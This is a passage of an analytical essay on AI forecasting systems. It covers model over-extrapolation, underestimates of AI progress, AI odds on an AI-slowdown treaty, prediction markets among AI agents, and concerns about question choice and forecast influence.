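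Merrill and colleagues simulated 50 epidemics, showed the models the first 60 steps of rising cases, and asked for forecasts up to 210 steps ahead. Public health measures later brought each epidemic under control. The correlation between a model's general ability and its accuracy was −0.62, meaning that more capable models tended to forecast less accurately. When growth was steady and then dropped in the same way, the correlation was +0.61. They also found that more capable models did worse on real data from Covid-19, US house prices before the 2008 crash, and hyperinflation.

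The stronger models identified the accelerating growth but extended it too far. In its forecast of late-1980s Brazilian prices, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that a currency reform might stabilise them. It followed the trend anyway, and its middle estimate was about seven million times too high.

Yes-or-no questions can hide such errors. Suppose two models both give a 90% chance that cases will exceed 10,000, and cases fall to 500. Both get a Brier score of 0.81, even if one model put the maximum at 50,000 cases and the other treated 50 million as quite possible.

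The result may not apply to the best forecasting systems. The main tests gave the models unlabelled numbers and little time to reason, while a system that can search the web would usually have information about what it was forecasting. Telling the models which country's Covid-19 cases the numbers showed, and when the data began, reversed the pattern. But identifying the data made no difference for hyperinflation.

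### Forecasting AI itself

According to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters in summer 2026 gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem that year. These are seven famous math problems, each with a $1 million prize. In September, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to the one about the equations of fluid flow, as Todd (2026) notes in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

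The Brier score for a 5% forecast of something that happens is

(0.05 − 1)² = 0.9025

The worst possible score is 1. But one such miss doesn't show that a forecaster is badly calibrated. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives twenty independent events a 5% chance each, one of them should happen on average.

The miss is still some evidence that forecasters are miscalibrated about AI. If they say 5% when the true chance is typically 20%, a surprise like this is four times as likely as it would be if they were calibrated. Someone who had thought the two possibilities equally likely should now think there is an 80% chance that the forecasters are miscalibrated in this way.

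Experts had been no more optimistic. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or help solve a Millennium problem by 2040. If the chance is the same in each of fifteen years, that is about 6% a year, or 3% for the half-year that remained in summer 2026. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher didn't expect AI to solve a problem of this kind until about 2054. Todd gave a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

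A better test is whether forecasts about AI usually err in the same direction. Todd went through a large number of them in October:

| What forecasters predicted | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
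| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Effect on GDP and employment | Not large so far (most forecasters) | Not large so far |

Todd's forecasts for the two tests were already higher than most people's. He concluded that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. Those who had been too optimistic were mainly the leaders of AI companies, and they were only slightly so. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* similarly found that superforecasters in a 2022 tournament underestimated AI progress more than other participants did.

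Not every forecast was too low. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports a median forecast of 40% for FrontierMath in 2025, and the actual score was 40.7%. The only large miss among the tests it discusses was 20 percentage points, on a cybersecurity test. An older analysis published by the grantmaker Open Philanthropy found that forecasters had underestimated scores on AI tests but overestimated growth in computing power and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators. The tendency to forecast too low is therefore clearest for what AI can do. The record on its economic effects is more mixed, since revenue grew faster than expected while GDP and employment barely changed.

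Todd's many misses may also come from one mistake. He says progress sped up in 2024, but that he and others weren't sure the faster trend would last, so his forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. An error like that makes forecasts about mathematics, programming and revenue too low at the same time. Forecasters could correct for it by raising every estimate, but the estimates would then be too high if progress slowed.

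### A treaty at 1%

For his July essay on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander asked two AI systems how likely the US and China were to sign a treaty slowing down AI, with cryptographic checks on what data centres were doing. FutureSearch's system estimated 1% and Preseen's estimated 2.2%. Alexander had an "uh oh" moment, because his movement had recently put its money and energy into bringing about such a treaty. He didn't accept the estimates, because he thought the question was too unlike those on which the systems had proved accurate. He also noted that AI experts had previously beaten superforecasters at predicting the course of AI.

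His first reason is good, since the benchmarks contain little evidence about treaties of this kind. The second is weaker, because those experts' record comes mostly from technical questions. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) looks back at a scenario for 2026 that the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. Its technical predictions mostly came true, but most of the political and cultural ones didn't, and a treaty depends heavily on politics. A treaty could also become more likely if AI advances faster than forecasters expect, so the systems' numbers may still be too low, but this argument doesn't provide a better estimate.

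Alexander could also have accepted the forecasts and kept supporting the project, because a donor needs to know how much the money would raise the chance of a treaty. Raising it from 1% to 2% might be very valuable, while spending the same money on something 50% likely might change nothing. Neither system's forecast included an estimate of this causal effect.

### Cheap forecasts, opinions and markets

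The essay's most convincing claim about how AI forecasts will be used is that people will request them on questions they would never have hired a team of experts to answer. A forecast costs $8, so a reader can order one about a new charity while reading the news. It doesn't have to beat the best humans to be useful, because the realistic alternative is usually a guess.

A probability alone may not help much, though. De Neufville, who works with Preseen, argues that decision-makers also need to know why something is likely and what would make it more or less so. He sees this as a strength of AI because a human team would take too long to explore every alternative. But the benchmarks score only the probabilities, so they provide little evidence of whether the explanations are any good. In the Brazilian example, the model's explanation included the right possibility, but its forecast didn't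 account for it.

Alexander also suggests that forecasts could become the "opinion layer" of AI. Companies train chatbots not to tell people how to vote, and he mostly approves. He would like chatbots to describe what the world might look like under each candidate and let voters choose. A chatbot might also tell someone wondering whether to marry that they had an 85% chance of divorce within five years. Developers could defend the method by pointing to its accuracy on past questions, and relying on it would be less partisan than having a company choose the AI's views.

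This is better than having chatbots flatter each user's existing opinions, but it's less neutral than it sounds. The question of what would happen under each candidate is causal, while the accuracy record comes from ordinary forecasting questions. Someone also has to choose which outcomes to mention. An answer that gives the chance of a recession under each candidate but leaves out abortion law would suit some voters better than others.

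Alexander wants to use prediction markets to settle disagreements between rival AI systems. People could trust whichever system won the most money, or use the market price as the forecast. He imagines hundreds of AI agents betting on every question until the remaining error is close to the minimum possible.

More agents help only if they make different mistakes. If any two agents' errors have a correlation of r, the variance of the average error of n equally good agents is

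variance for one agent × (r + (1 − r) ÷ n)

With r at 0.8, even a thousand agents reduce the variance by only about 20%. Agents built on the same few language models may well be this correlated. Markets also can't settle a bet on something nobody will observe, such as what would have happened if the other candidate had won. Alexander says this in the essay, and it would leave many of the most heated political arguments unsettled.

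He doubts that people will listen. He sees people who build or invest in AI repeating claims online that their own chatbots would immediately correct. He hopes that years of good forecasts will slowly build trust in AI, much as he thinks a few bad calls destroyed trust in experts. He admits that he rejected the AI systems himself the first time their answers seriously challenged his views.

### Choosing what to ask

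Good Judgment objects that a good forecast is useless if it answers the wrong question. Hatch wrote in August that in fields such as geopolitics the question is "often half the battle", and that no leaderboard measures how well forecasters choose it. Good Judgment gets its topics from decision-makers and sells this service, so it benefits if clients accept the argument.

Its evidence that AI is bad at writing questions is a year old. In *$1 Trillion into AI, and It Still Can't Ask the Right Questions*, Adler (2025) describes asking four chatbots for forecasting questions about the war in Ukraine. ChatGPT favoured questions about UN action, although Russia can veto Security Council resolutions. Gemini assumed that exact casualty figures would be available. Claude asked whether sanctions would pass a 50% threshold without saying how to measure them, and Grok wrote questions that nobody could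 settle until long after the fighting ended. Adler leads the company's question team, so he was judging tools that compete with his own work.

*Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at FutureSearch that generates varied questions and later works out the answers. The system could fix the faults Adler found, but even clear questions may not be worth asking.

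The Forecasting Research Institute's *Conditional Trees* shows how much the choice of questions can matter. The institute interviewed experts to find questions whose answers would most change people's estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. Eight superforecasters then judged how informative the questions were. By their judgments, the questions resolving in 2030 were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting sites. Eight people is a small sample, but a difference that large suggests that better questions could help more than a slightly more accurate forecaster.

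Harford worries about what people lose when they stop forecasting for themselves. He compares handing forecasting to AI with having it write an essay, which may turn out well but spares the person the thinking. Planning for different futures brings experts and decision-makers together to think through what might happen. He also cites research by Tetlock, Mellers and Hal Arkes showing that taking part in forecasting tournaments tends to reduce political polarisation. The loss matters most for governments and companies that would otherwise do the exercise, and less for questions nobody would have convened a panel to answer, such as whether colds will halve by 2040.

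Harford also points out that forecasts can change what they predict. If a trusted AI system gives a candidate a 10% chance of winning, donors may leave, and the candidate may lose partly because of the forecast. The system would then score well on a result it helped cause. A forecaster that hundreds of millions of people consult might have this influence, unlike an obscure tournament bot, and Harford is uneasy that some of the world's most powerful companies would control such a forecaster.
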